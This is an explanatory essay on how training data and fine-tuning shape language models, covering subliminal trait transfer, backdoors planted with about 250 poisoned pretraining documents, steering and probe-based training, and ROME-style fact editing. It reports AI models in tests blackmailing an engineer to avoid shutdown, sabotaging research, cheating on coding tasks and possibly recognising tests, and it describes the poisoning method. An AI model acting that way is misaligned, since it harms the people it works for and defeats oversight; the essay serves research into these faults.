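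In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported a more extreme case, called subliminal learning, in which training data changes a model in a way that nobody reading the data would expect. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They instructed a model, the teacher, to love an animal and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They kept only the replies made up entirely of numbers and separators. Then they fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of these replies and asked it about its favourite animal. When the teacher's animal was the wolf, a student with its default standing instructions mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers, compared with 8.9% before fine-tuning. With instructions that called the student ChatGPT, in both training and testing, the figure reached 97.9%.

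The effect can be fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The preference was strongest when this addition was medium-sized and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also mostly disappeared when the student's standing instructions during the test differed from those during training. They concluded that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. But in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained all the weights of a 160-million-weight model, and it still picked up a preference. This shows that the effect doesn't depend on LoRA, although LoRA affects its strength.

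Traits other than favourite animals can pass between models in this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), training a student on a better teacher's answers to general instructions raised its accuracy at counting letters by 32.5 points to 59.8%. A student built on a different base model gained almost nothing. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of animal preferences between two model families. Tang and colleagues found some transfer between models that differed in their starting weights, data or design, but it was usually much weaker. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students developed a stronger preference than any control student, and their median gain was 35 points. When the two had different starting weights and saw their pretraining data in a different order, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

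This is a serious problem for the idea that data is source code. The rules of a programming language determine what a line of source code means, but the effect of training on a list of numbers depends on the model being trained. A person could inspect the list closely without learning that it will make one model express a fondness for wolves and leave another unchanged.

A tool that uses the model itself can do better. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) kept a model's weights fixed and searched for the instruction that would make it most likely to produce a given set of numbers. The search first produced a list of vectors, which the model then put into words. In 18 of 20 runs, the resulting text named the right animal. For the cat numbers, it described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". A developer who has both the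 model and the right tool may therefore be able to interpret data that a person can't interpret by reading it.

Other harmful data is easy to recognise but hard to find. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied backdoors planted through pretraining data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up about one in every 620,000 tokens.

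Before this, researchers had generally assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. The experiment suggests that the number of documents matters instead, so a partial clean-up may achieve nothing. If an attacker has planted 500 documents and the developer finds half of them, the remaining 250 are still enough. The participant in Debian's debate who thought it was hard but possible to search a huge dataset for tampering may be right, but the search has to find nearly all the planted documents.

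Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and more complex ones may need more documents. In a related test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

### Adding text instead of removing it

Developers can also correct a model by adding data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about AI affects how a model behaves in the role of an AI assistant. They compared four models with 6.9 billion weights that differed only in this part of their data. One trained on ordinary web text. For another, a word-based filter removed most discussion of AI and much other text, flagging about 9% of the data in all. The other two trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents,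 about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

The test had 4,174 short scenarios, each with a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in about two thirds of the scenarios, and the team left out the rest to see whether the effect would spread to them. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any later training.

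| Text about AI in the data | Scenarios like those in the documents | Held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the improvement extended to scenarios that the new documents did not cover. Tice and colleagues suggest that the model trained on filtered data had no examples of an AI facing such a choice, whereas many of the added documents showed an AI considering the misaligned action and rejecting it. In ordinary debugging, by contrast, deleting the faulty line is often the whole repair.

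All four models then went through the same later training to turn them into assistants. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text, so the correction lasted to some extent. But the model trained on documents about AI behaving badly also ended up better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues think that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. Few people reading those documents would have predicted this, so even when training data is plain English, reading it only partly reveals how it will affect a model.

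The added text also made the correction less local, lowering average scores on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 points. Choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well through a long task, so how far the correction extends in real use remains unknown.

### What a full retraining run costs, and what it proves

Each of these four models took about 20,000 chip-hours to train on Nvidia H100s, or about $40,000 at the $2 per chip-hour that *Olmo 3* assumes. That is modest for pretraining, but Tice and colleagues could still afford only one random seed for each model. The fall from 45% to 9% is probably too large to be due to the choice of seed, but the rise from 45% to 51% and the small losses in general ability could be.

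Attribution cannot remove this uncertainty. Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected error of any prediction about a retrained model into two parts:

expected squared error = (prediction − average result)² + variance of the results

Here the average and the variance are over training runs with the same data but different random choices. A better method can shrink the first part but not the second, because the data did not cause that variation. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore try to predict how a change in the data shifts the whole range of possible results. Influence scores vary too. In *f-INE* (2025), three widely used methods gave inconsistent scores when only the order of the training data changed.

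Using the same seed for the old and new runs removes the variation between repeats on identical data, but deleting a document is itself a small change, and its effect can grow during training. MAGIC avoids this problem only by requiring a smooth training procedure, in which a small change to the data has a proportionate effect. Ilyas and Engstrom note that many standard procedures are not smooth.

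The remaining option is to train many times. Suppose the rate of misaligned answers typically varies by 3 percentage points from one seed to the next. The difference between one old run and one new run then varies by about 3 × √2 = 4.2 points, so a 5-point improvement like the one Paulo and colleagues measured could easily be luck. With twelve runs of each version, the uncertainty falls to 3 × √(2/12) = 1.2 points, and an improvement of that size is unlikely to be luck. Paulo and colleagues could train twelve times because they were only fine-tuning on a few thousand examples. Twelve full training runs of each version would cost $66 million at the price *Olmo 3* gives.

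## Correcting a finished model by further training

Few developers can pay for a full training run each time a model misbehaves. Most instead start from the finished weights, write examples of better behaviour or a rule for scoring it, and train the model a little longer.

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies a prompt x and a good reply y, and each step makes that reply more likely:

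θ ← θ + η · ∇ log p(y | x; θ)

Here p is the probability that the network gives to the reply, and η sets the size of the step. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes the reply itself and receives a score R, called the reward. The simplest update is

θ ← θ + η · (R − b) · ∇ log p(y | x; θ)

where b is the average reward on that prompt. Replies that score above average become more likely, and the rest become less likely.

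The developer chooses the input x, and either the target output y or the rule that sets the reward R. The gradient, which depends on all of the model's current weights, determines which of those billions of weights change. Someone who writes an example of an assistant declining to commit blackmail can't tell from the example whether training on it will make the model more honest in general or only more careful with email.

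### Teaching Claude Why

Anthropic ran into this problem with its Claude 4 models. In 2025 the company reported testing models from across the industry as agents in fictional dilemmas, and some of them blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to correct this. The main test averaged results from three scenarios that tempt the model to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

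They concluded that Claude's safety training had a gap. Almost all of it was chats in which the model had no tools, so when acting as an agent, the model fell back on what it had learned about AI in pretraining, much of it from science fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

Kutasov and colleagues first tried training Sonnet 4 on cases like the test. They generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation, and fine-tuned the model on them. This barely helped. They then generated the replies again with an extra instruction, for example to be open about uncertainty and leave final decisions to humans, and deleted the instruction before training. Training on the new replies worked far better. These replies discussed the ethics of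 the situation more often, whereas the old ones had tended to ignore the chance to misbehave.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned actions on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting temptation in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

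The last dataset is very different from the test because a user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one transcript, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to affect more of the network without human approval. The assistant declines to name a threshold, explains why people who know the grid should set it, and suggests ways to speed up approval. The whole dataset contains less than a tenth as much data as the largest K2 model was trained on in a single step of pretraining.

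Claude wrote these transcripts in several passes. In the last pass, it rewrote each reply to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should think and behave. Training on the transcripts without that rewrite left the misalignment rate at 19%, almost as high as with no further training. Both versions gave advice on the same dilemmas, and a developer skimming them might not have guessed that only the rewritten version would lower the rate much.

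Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit covering many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on cases like the test did not reduce misalignment in the audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, shows the same pattern. It was trained on scenarios like the test and almost never blackmails anyone in it. In situations far from that training, however, it misbehaves much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios.

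Another set of experiments began with base models, which have only been pretrained. These models trained on synthetic documents discussing the constitution, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, along with stories about AI systems that behave well, and then on ordinary chats. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. This result can't be ranked against those in the table because the test and the models were different. Adding about 12,000 stories in which characters set healthy boundaries or stay calm in hard conversations cut misalignment by a factor of 1.3 to 3, although few of the stories were related to blackmail. The models also learned the constitution's content better from documents than from the same material rewritten as questions and answers. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the chat format partly teaches the assistant to make things up when asked about the topic.

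The improvement lasted through a later round of RL aimed at harmlessness, and the models trained on the documents still did better than the one that was not. This was an easy test of durability, since the later training pushed in the same direction. Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if later training rewarded cheating. The correction also depended partly on the name "Claude", since models gave different answers about what "Claude" thinks and what "you" think.

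### Rewarding good behaviour

OpenAI tried a similar correction through the reward. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard RL run in which 5% of the data was replaced with difficult conversations in areas such as health, law and business. In these conversations, the reward favoured fifteen traits, including honesty, caution about irreversible harm and openness to correction. A comparison model received the same amount of training on standard data alone.

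The corrected model did better on 44 of 53 tests that the team had not trained on, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. When all the new conversations were about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. For example, it cheated less on impossible coding tasks.

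Jagadeesh and colleagues then kept the original conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. This produced no significant improvement on ten representative tests, whereas the original reward had improved seven. A developer can therefore predict little about what an RL correction will do from the prompts alone, without knowing how the replies were scored.

The correction was less local than the team wanted, as refusals in everyday chats rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. Refusing more can raise a safety score, but the corrected model also did better on 19 of 20 tests when the team compared only the cases where neither model refused. The model may also have learned to recognise tests. It improved on 14 of 16 tests built from real users' conversations, but by an average of only 3.6 points, so the larger average gain may overstate what users would notice.

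To measure durability, the team fine-tuned the corrected model on bad medical advice. Its scores on three broad alignment tests fell by an average of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.36 for a model without the correction. But that model had not been through RL, so the protection may come from RL in general.

### How the same examples can teach different lessons

Training examples specify the right answer only for the cases they cover. How the network generalizes to other cases depends on the features it already has.

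A model with two weights is enough to show this. One of its features is active when somebody asks for advice, and the other when the subject is extreme sports. The model's recklessness is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the two activations and both weights start at zero. Somebody fine-tunes it on reckless advice about extreme sports until its recklessness on those examples reaches 1. Each step changes a weight in proportion to the activation it multiplies:

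Δwᵢ = η · (1 − recklessness) · xᵢ

Both features are active in every example, so the data doesn't show which one the model should associate with what it learns. The table gives the result for three models that differ only in how strongly they represent each feature. A medical question activates only the advice feature.

| Advice feature, x₁ | Sports feature, x₂ | Learned weights, w₁ and w₂ | Recklessness on a medical question |
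|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.4 and 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.2 |

All three models were trained on the same examples and are equally reckless about extreme sports, so a developer who tested only that would think them identical. Their differences come entirely from what they were like before this training. Earlier training can therefore change what a model learns from later examples.

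*Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), a companion paper to *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this idea on open models. In midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, the models were trained on synthetic documents about a model spec, which is a written account of how a model should behave. They then went through ordinary alignment fine-tuning. For Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, the combination cut misaligned actions in agentic dilemmas from 54% to 7%. Fine-tuning alone, using a method that teaches the model to reason through the spec before it answers, cut them to 14%. The same fine-tuning examples also generalised differently depending on which spec the midtraining documents described. These results are evidence that the approach works outside Anthropic's own models.

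Adding a single sentence to the training prompts can also change what a model learns. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) used training examples of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, that normally cause emergent misalignment. Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to these examples, and leaving it out after training, substantially reduced the wider misbehaviour. In the two-weight model, such an instruction would supply some of the recklessness, leaving less for training to add to the weights.

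*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moved the inoculation into an earlier training stage. After models were fine-tuned on risky advice, misalignment on other subjects was 17% with the inoculation and 41% without it. The prompt worked about as well on those subjects, and better on questions close to the training data.

### When a correction spoils the test

A test with three scenarios is useful only if a model's behaviour in them indicates how it behaves in thousands of untested situations. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of cases, both in the test and elsewhere. Training it on imitations of the test might reduce misbehaviour to 1% in the test but only to 18% elsewhere. The developer would then have a model that is nearly as bad as before and a test that can no longer detect the problem. A crude version of this in programming is to make a failing test pass by writing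 its expected answer into the program.

For this reason, Kutasov and colleagues consider it risky to train on cases like those in the test. They think it is sensible for a narrow fault, such as a weakness to one known trick, where the tested cases are the whole problem. Blackmail was a symptom of a wider problem, so they looked for training data unlike the test, so that a better score would still be evidence of better behaviour elsewhere.

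Adding good examples can hide a fault in much the same way. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chats. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to standard test questions were misaligned. When the researchers asked for the answers as Python strings, which resemble the insecure code, 25% were misaligned.

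Harmless training after the insecure code worked better. After 10,000 harmless chats, the rate of misaligned answers was close to zero on the standard questions and 0.41% with the Python format. In inoculated models, prompts structured like the inoculating instruction could bring the bad behaviour back, even when they meant the opposite. A developer who knows what the bad data looked like can test such cues, but one who inherited the model may not know which to try.

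### Using features to guide training

In all these methods, the developer controls only the text and the reward. Two methods published in 2025 also let the developer specify what the model should not learn, in terms of its activations.

The first comes from *Persona vectors*, by Chen, Arditi and colleagues. A persona vector is a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to a character trait, such as sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. The vector is the difference between the model's average activations when it shows the trait and when it doesn't, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. These directions seem stable, since *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that vectors taken from early in pretraining still steer the finished model.

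Preventative steering adds the persona vector v to the activations at every token during fine-tuning, and the developer removes the vector before anyone uses the model. The vector pushes the model towards the fault during training, so the weights learn less of it. In the two-weight model, if steering supplies 0.8 of the recklessness, the weights have only 0.2 left to learn. With equal features, each weight rises to 0.1, and recklessness on a medical question is 0.1 instead of 0.5 once the steering is removed.

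Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, used preventative steering while teaching a model with 7 billion weights 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff. Training on unfamiliar facts can make a model more likely to hallucinate, because it can't easily distinguish new facts from invented ones. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93% but also increased hallucination. Steering during training brought hallucination back to its original level and kept accuracy at 79%. Steering the finished model to suppress hallucination reduced accuracy to 37% and also damaged general knowledge.

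Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, got weaker results on three models. They fine-tuned on data that showed sycophancy or hallucination directly, which raised the trait to between 89% and 100%. At the strongest setting, steering left sycophancy at 28% to 76% and hallucination at 70% to 95%. The two studies don't contradict each other, because Tang and Murillo used worse data and steered at one layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered at all of them.

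More worryingly, the effects of steering were not confined to the behavior it targeted. General knowledge and fluency hardly changed, but refusals did. Steering against hallucination cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded on one test from 61% to 22% for one model and from 91% to 6% for another. This improvement was unintended, and it was larger than the effect on hallucination itself. Steering against sycophancy raised compliance with unsafe requests on some tests and lowered it on others. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller changes may be noise.

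Persona vectors can also screen data before training. The developer runs each example through the model, averages the activations over the reply, and measures how far that average points along the vector:

score = (h̄ · v) / ‖v‖

A high score suggests that the example would teach the trait, which gives a warning before training begins. The warning covers only traits that already have a vector, so, as *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) points out, the screen can't flag a fault that nobody anticipated. The paper applied eight such vectors to two sets of training data that implanted the same false facts in different ways. Only the sycophancy score separated the two sets on every fact, and even that was hard to interpret as a sign of misalignment.

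The other method is concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), by Casademunt, Juang and colleagues. It removes a concept from the activations while the model trains:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on the data in the ordinary way.
2. Run the original and the copy on the same text, and find the main directions in which their activations differ.
3. For each direction, have a person or a language model read the passages that activate it most, and mark the directions that represent an unwanted concept.
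4. Fine-tune the original model again. At the chosen layers, replace h with h − QQᵀh, where the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the marked directions. This removes the part of h that lies along them, so training cannot use it.
5. Remove the replacement when training ends.

In the two-weight model, this means setting the advice feature to zero during fine-tuning. Its weight stays fixed, the sports weight rises to 1, and the model ends up fully reckless about extreme sports and not at all reckless about medicine. Steering reduces how much the weights learn, while ablation restricts which features the model can use to learn. Step 3 of ablation also gives the developer a readable list of concepts to accept or reject, but the method works only if the developer recognises the bad ones.

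*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on nine tasks. In each, the training data taught both a wanted trait, such as answering in French, and an unwanted one, such as giving harmful advice. On average, preventative steering gave a better balance than concept ablation between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one. The paper's version of ablation took its directions from a model trained only on the unwanted trait, so the comparison may understate how well the original method works.

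Their own method trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter, on the unwanted trait. This adapter stays attached and frozen while a second one learns from the mixed data, and the developer then discards the first. Versions of this method gave the best balance of all, but the uncertainty was too wide to say by how much. The method also worked on traits that no prompt could bring out, such as writing in a cipher the model didn't know. The basic version left almost none of the hidden triggers that inoculation prompts can create.

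### The objection to training on interpretability readings

Many people in AI safety are wary of using interpretability tools in training at all. A tool that detects bad intentions in a model's activations is valuable because the model has not been trained to evade it. Critics have called training against such a detector "the most forbidden technique". In a passage quoted in *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability", because the training produces some better thoughts and some bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

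This is the problem of the spoiled test again, with a reading of the activations in place of a score for behaviour. It applies most directly when the reading is part of the objective. Preventative steering and concept ablation don't reward a model for a low reading, because the objective is still to reproduce the training replies. They may still have the problem to some degree, because if an unwanted concept helps to predict those replies, training could rebuild it along directions that the developer didn't remove.

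The essay that quotes Yudkowsky accepts the argument but replies that some ways of training may greatly reduce misalignment while reducing interpretability only a little. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, makes a more modest case in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. Nanda doesn't know whether the practice would be good for the most advanced models, and thinks it would be very awkward to use on them today, but considers it a mistake not to find out. Steven Byrnes, in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, compares the practice to human social instincts, which are less reliably kind than they seem in theory, and concludes that it is at least not obviously doomed. Goodfire, an interpretability company with a commercial interest in the answer, is more enthusiastic. Its *intentional design* criticizes the current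 cycle of training, testing and guessing again, and argues that developers could instead steer training while it runs.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) put the objection to an experiment. A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from the activations. The simplest kind computes z = w · h + b and classifies the text as harmful if z is above zero. The researchers took models that comply with harmful requests and trained them to minimise

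average of max(0, 1 + z) over the reply's tokens + β · (drift from the original model on harmless requests)

The first term reaches zero only when every token is well on the harmless side, and β sets the weight of the second.

The objection proved correct when the probe stayed fixed. Training soon moved the activations to the probe's harmless side, but the model kept complying with harmful requests. When the researchers instead refitted the probe after every update, using 750 harmful and 750 harmless labelled replies, harmful compliance fell substantially. The versions they selected kept at least 95% of the original model's general ability. A similar procedure made another model more honest under pressure. In these cases, new probes trained on the corrected models could still detect harmfulness or dishonesty about as well as before.

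The new behaviour sometimes differed from what a developer would have written. The corrected models seldom refused harmful requests and often reinterpreted them as harmless ones. When asked how to make a bomb, one model explained how to cook a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas.

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, trained a model with about a billion weights against toxicity and also found that new probes could still detect it afterwards. They expect probes to be more useful for faults such as deception, which are harder to see in a model's output. But refitting a probe requires examples correctly labelled as deceptive or honest, and those are hardest to obtain when a model deceives well. Neither experiment involved a model that was hiding something its trainers had no examples of, the case that worries the critics most.

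## Writing new facts into the weights

In fine-tuning, the gradient determines which weights change. Model editing instead starts from a theory of where a network stores its facts and uses it to calculate the change. Suppose a model finished training before Lionel Messi moved to Inter Miami and still says he plays for Paris Saint-Germain. An editing method takes the subject (Messi), the relation (plays for) and the new object (Inter Miami), and computes new values for one or a few of the network's weight matrices.

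### A layer as a memory

Each transformer layer contains an MLP, which consists of two matrices with a non-linear function between them. The first matrix turns the residual stream at one token into a longer list of numbers, and the second turns that list into the vector that the MLP adds back to the stream. In 2021 Geva and colleagues proposed that the MLP works like a memory, in which the longer list is a key and the second matrix, W, returns the matching value. In this theory, when the text has just mentioned the Space Needle, the key represents the Space Needle and the value carries what the network has learned about it, including that it is in Seattle.

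Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for this memory in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The researchers save the activations from a normal first run. In the second run, they add random noise to the tokens of the subject's name, which usually stops the model from giving the right answer. In the third, they keep the noise but restore some of the saved activations. If the right answer becomes likely again, those activations must have carried information about the fact.

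Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation, in layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring the outputs of ten neighbouring MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers look up facts about a subject as the model processes the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to where it is used.

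### The rank-one edit

Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), adds one new pair to this memory and disturbs the old pairs as little as possible. Let K be a matrix whose columns are the stored keys, and V a matrix whose columns are their values. Meng and colleagues assume that W already stores these pairs as well as it can, so it minimises the total squared error ‖WK − V‖². At the minimum the slope is zero, which gives

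W K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ

The edited matrix W′ should also keep this error small, but it must return exactly the value v for the new key k. The standard way to minimise something under such a condition is to add the condition to the formula, multiplied by an unknown vector Λ:

½‖W′K − V‖² − Λᵀ(W′k − v)

Setting the slope to zero again gives

W′ K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ + Λ kᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from this one, and writing C for KKᵀ, leaves

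(W′ − W) C = Λ kᵀ, so W′ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k)ᵀ

The condition W′k = v then determines Λ, and the result is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Here v − Wk is the gap between the value the developer wants and the one W returns now. C measures how heavily the stored keys use each direction. Nobody has a list of those keys, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from a sample of Wikipedia text. The change is a rank-one matrix, meaning one column of numbers multiplied by one row. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how to use this distinctive structure to identify the edited layer.

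In the smallest useful example, W and C are both the 2×2 identity matrix, so the memory returns every key unchanged. The edit should make the key k = (1, 0) return v = (0, 1). The gap v − Wk is (−1, 1), the denominator is 1, and the formula gives

W′ = [[0, 0], [1, 1]]

| Key | Value before the edit | Value after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1.4) |

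The edit works, and the key at right angles to k keeps its value. But nobody asked for a change to (0.8, 0.6), and its value has moved a long way. For any key q, the value moves by

(v − Wk) × (C⁻¹k)ᵀq / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The fraction measures how much q overlaps with k. It is 1 for k itself, 0 for (0, 1) and 0.8 for (0.8, 0.6). Overlap is useful when q comes from a different wording of the same question, because the correction then reaches the new wording, but it is harmful when q belongs to another subject. The formula therefore involves a trade-off between reach and locality.

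C gives some protection. If the memory had stored (0.8, 0.6) nine more times, C would change and the same edit would move each entry of that key's value by 0.19 instead of 0.8. But the damage would shift to (0, 1), which would now return about (1.02, −0.02). Two dimensions leave very little room to avoid such damage, while the keys of a real layer have thousands of dimensions.

To use the formula, the developer needs k and v. To get k, ROME runs the model on about fifty texts that end with the subject's name, each with a different random beginning, and averages the keys at the last token of the name. It finds v by gradient descent, adjusting only this vector until the model gives the new answer. A penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as the same kind of thing.

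Meng and colleagues compiled CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements, to test the method. They used false statements because a model is unlikely to have learned them already. The table gives results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 of the statements.

| Method | New answer to the edited prompt | New answer to paraphrases | Old answer kept for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
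| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME was the only method Meng and colleagues tested that did well in all three columns. The scoring was lenient, though, because an edit counted as successful whenever the new answer became more probable than the old one, even if the model would have produced neither answer. In free text, after an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model also wrote that he had invented the first vaccine, which was not part of the edit. Meng and colleagues warned that edited models generate plausible new claims with no basis in evidence, and they presented ROME as a research tool rather than a practical way to maintain a model.

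### Many facts at once

ROME writes one fact at a time. The same team's *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced MEMIT, which handles about a hundred times as many edits as earlier approaches. It replaces the strict condition with a compromise between new pairs and old ones. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, write the quantity to minimise as

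λ₁‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + λ₂‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²

K₁ and V₁ hold the new keys and values, K₀ and V₀ the old ones, and Δ is the change to the weights. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each group counts. The best Δ is

Δ = λ₁ R K₁ᵀ (λ₁K₁K₁ᵀ + λ₂K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹

where R = V₁ − WK₁ contains the gap for each new fact. In the 2×2 example, equal weights make the key (1, 0) return (0.5, 0.5), halfway between its old value and the new one. With λ₁ nine times as large as λ₂, it returns (0.1, 0.9). MEMIT also divides the work among several layers, so that no single matrix has to change very much.

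As λ₁ grows without limit, the edit must store the new facts exactly, and the formula becomes ROME's. *AlphaEdit* (2024) takes the opposite limit, where the old values must not change at all. It restricts the edit to directions in which the stored keys have no component (the null space of K₀). Suppose keys have three entries but every stored key has a zero in the third. To change the value for the new key (0.8, 0, 0.6), the method can write only into the column of W that multiplies the third entry. Every stored key multiplies that column by zero, so the stored values don't change.

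The drawback is that the edit must be larger. The third entry of the new key is only 0.6, so the numbers in that column must be 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times the gap. The edit will greatly change the output for any later text whose key has a large third entry. Real keys also use almost every direction a little, so AlphaEdit has to treat the least used ones as free.

### How well single edits work in realistic use

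Published tests of these methods often report success rates near 100%. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) checked whether edited models gave the right answer when someone simply asked them a question. They assembled 19,249 questions from three standard sets, selected those that a model answered wrongly, and edited in the right answer to each. By the usual scoring, the six methods they tested succeeded about 96% of the time. Under ordinary question-answering conditions, the methods averaged 38.5% on the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2.

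Most of the gap came from two practices in the older tests. One is teacher forcing, in which the test supplies the correct earlier tokens of an answer when checking the next one. If the answer is "Horacio Coppola", the model gets credit for "Coppola" even if it would never have produced "Horacio" by itself. The other is cutting the output to the length of the right answer. One edited model answered a question about April Fools' Day with "April 1st", then said that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. The older tests would have scored only the first two words. When Yang and colleagues let Llama 3 finish its answers naturally, ROME's success rate fell from 78.3% to 55.6%.

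The older tests also used the same prompt for editing and testing, and gave partial credit for answers that were partly right.

The 38.5% average understates how well the more direct edits worked, because two of the six methods store edits in added modules and scored only 1.2% and 21.6%. ROME reached 58.5%, MEMIT 55.2% and a form of fine-tuning 61.1%. On Llama 3, ROME beat the same fine-tuning method by 69.1% to 56.0%. A single edit therefore fixes a wrong answer somewhat more than half the time, but whether it beats fine-tuning depends on the model.

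### Facts that follow from the edit

Yang and colleagues asked only about the edited fact and unrelated ones. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested facts related to the edited one. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has thousands of edits and six kinds of follow-up question. One edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

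| Test | What the edited model should answer |
|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Prince is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe |
| Facts about the new object | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Facts that lead to the subject | The founder of Paisley Park Records has Carminowe as a sibling |
| Other names | Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
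| Other relations | Prince's mother is the same as before |

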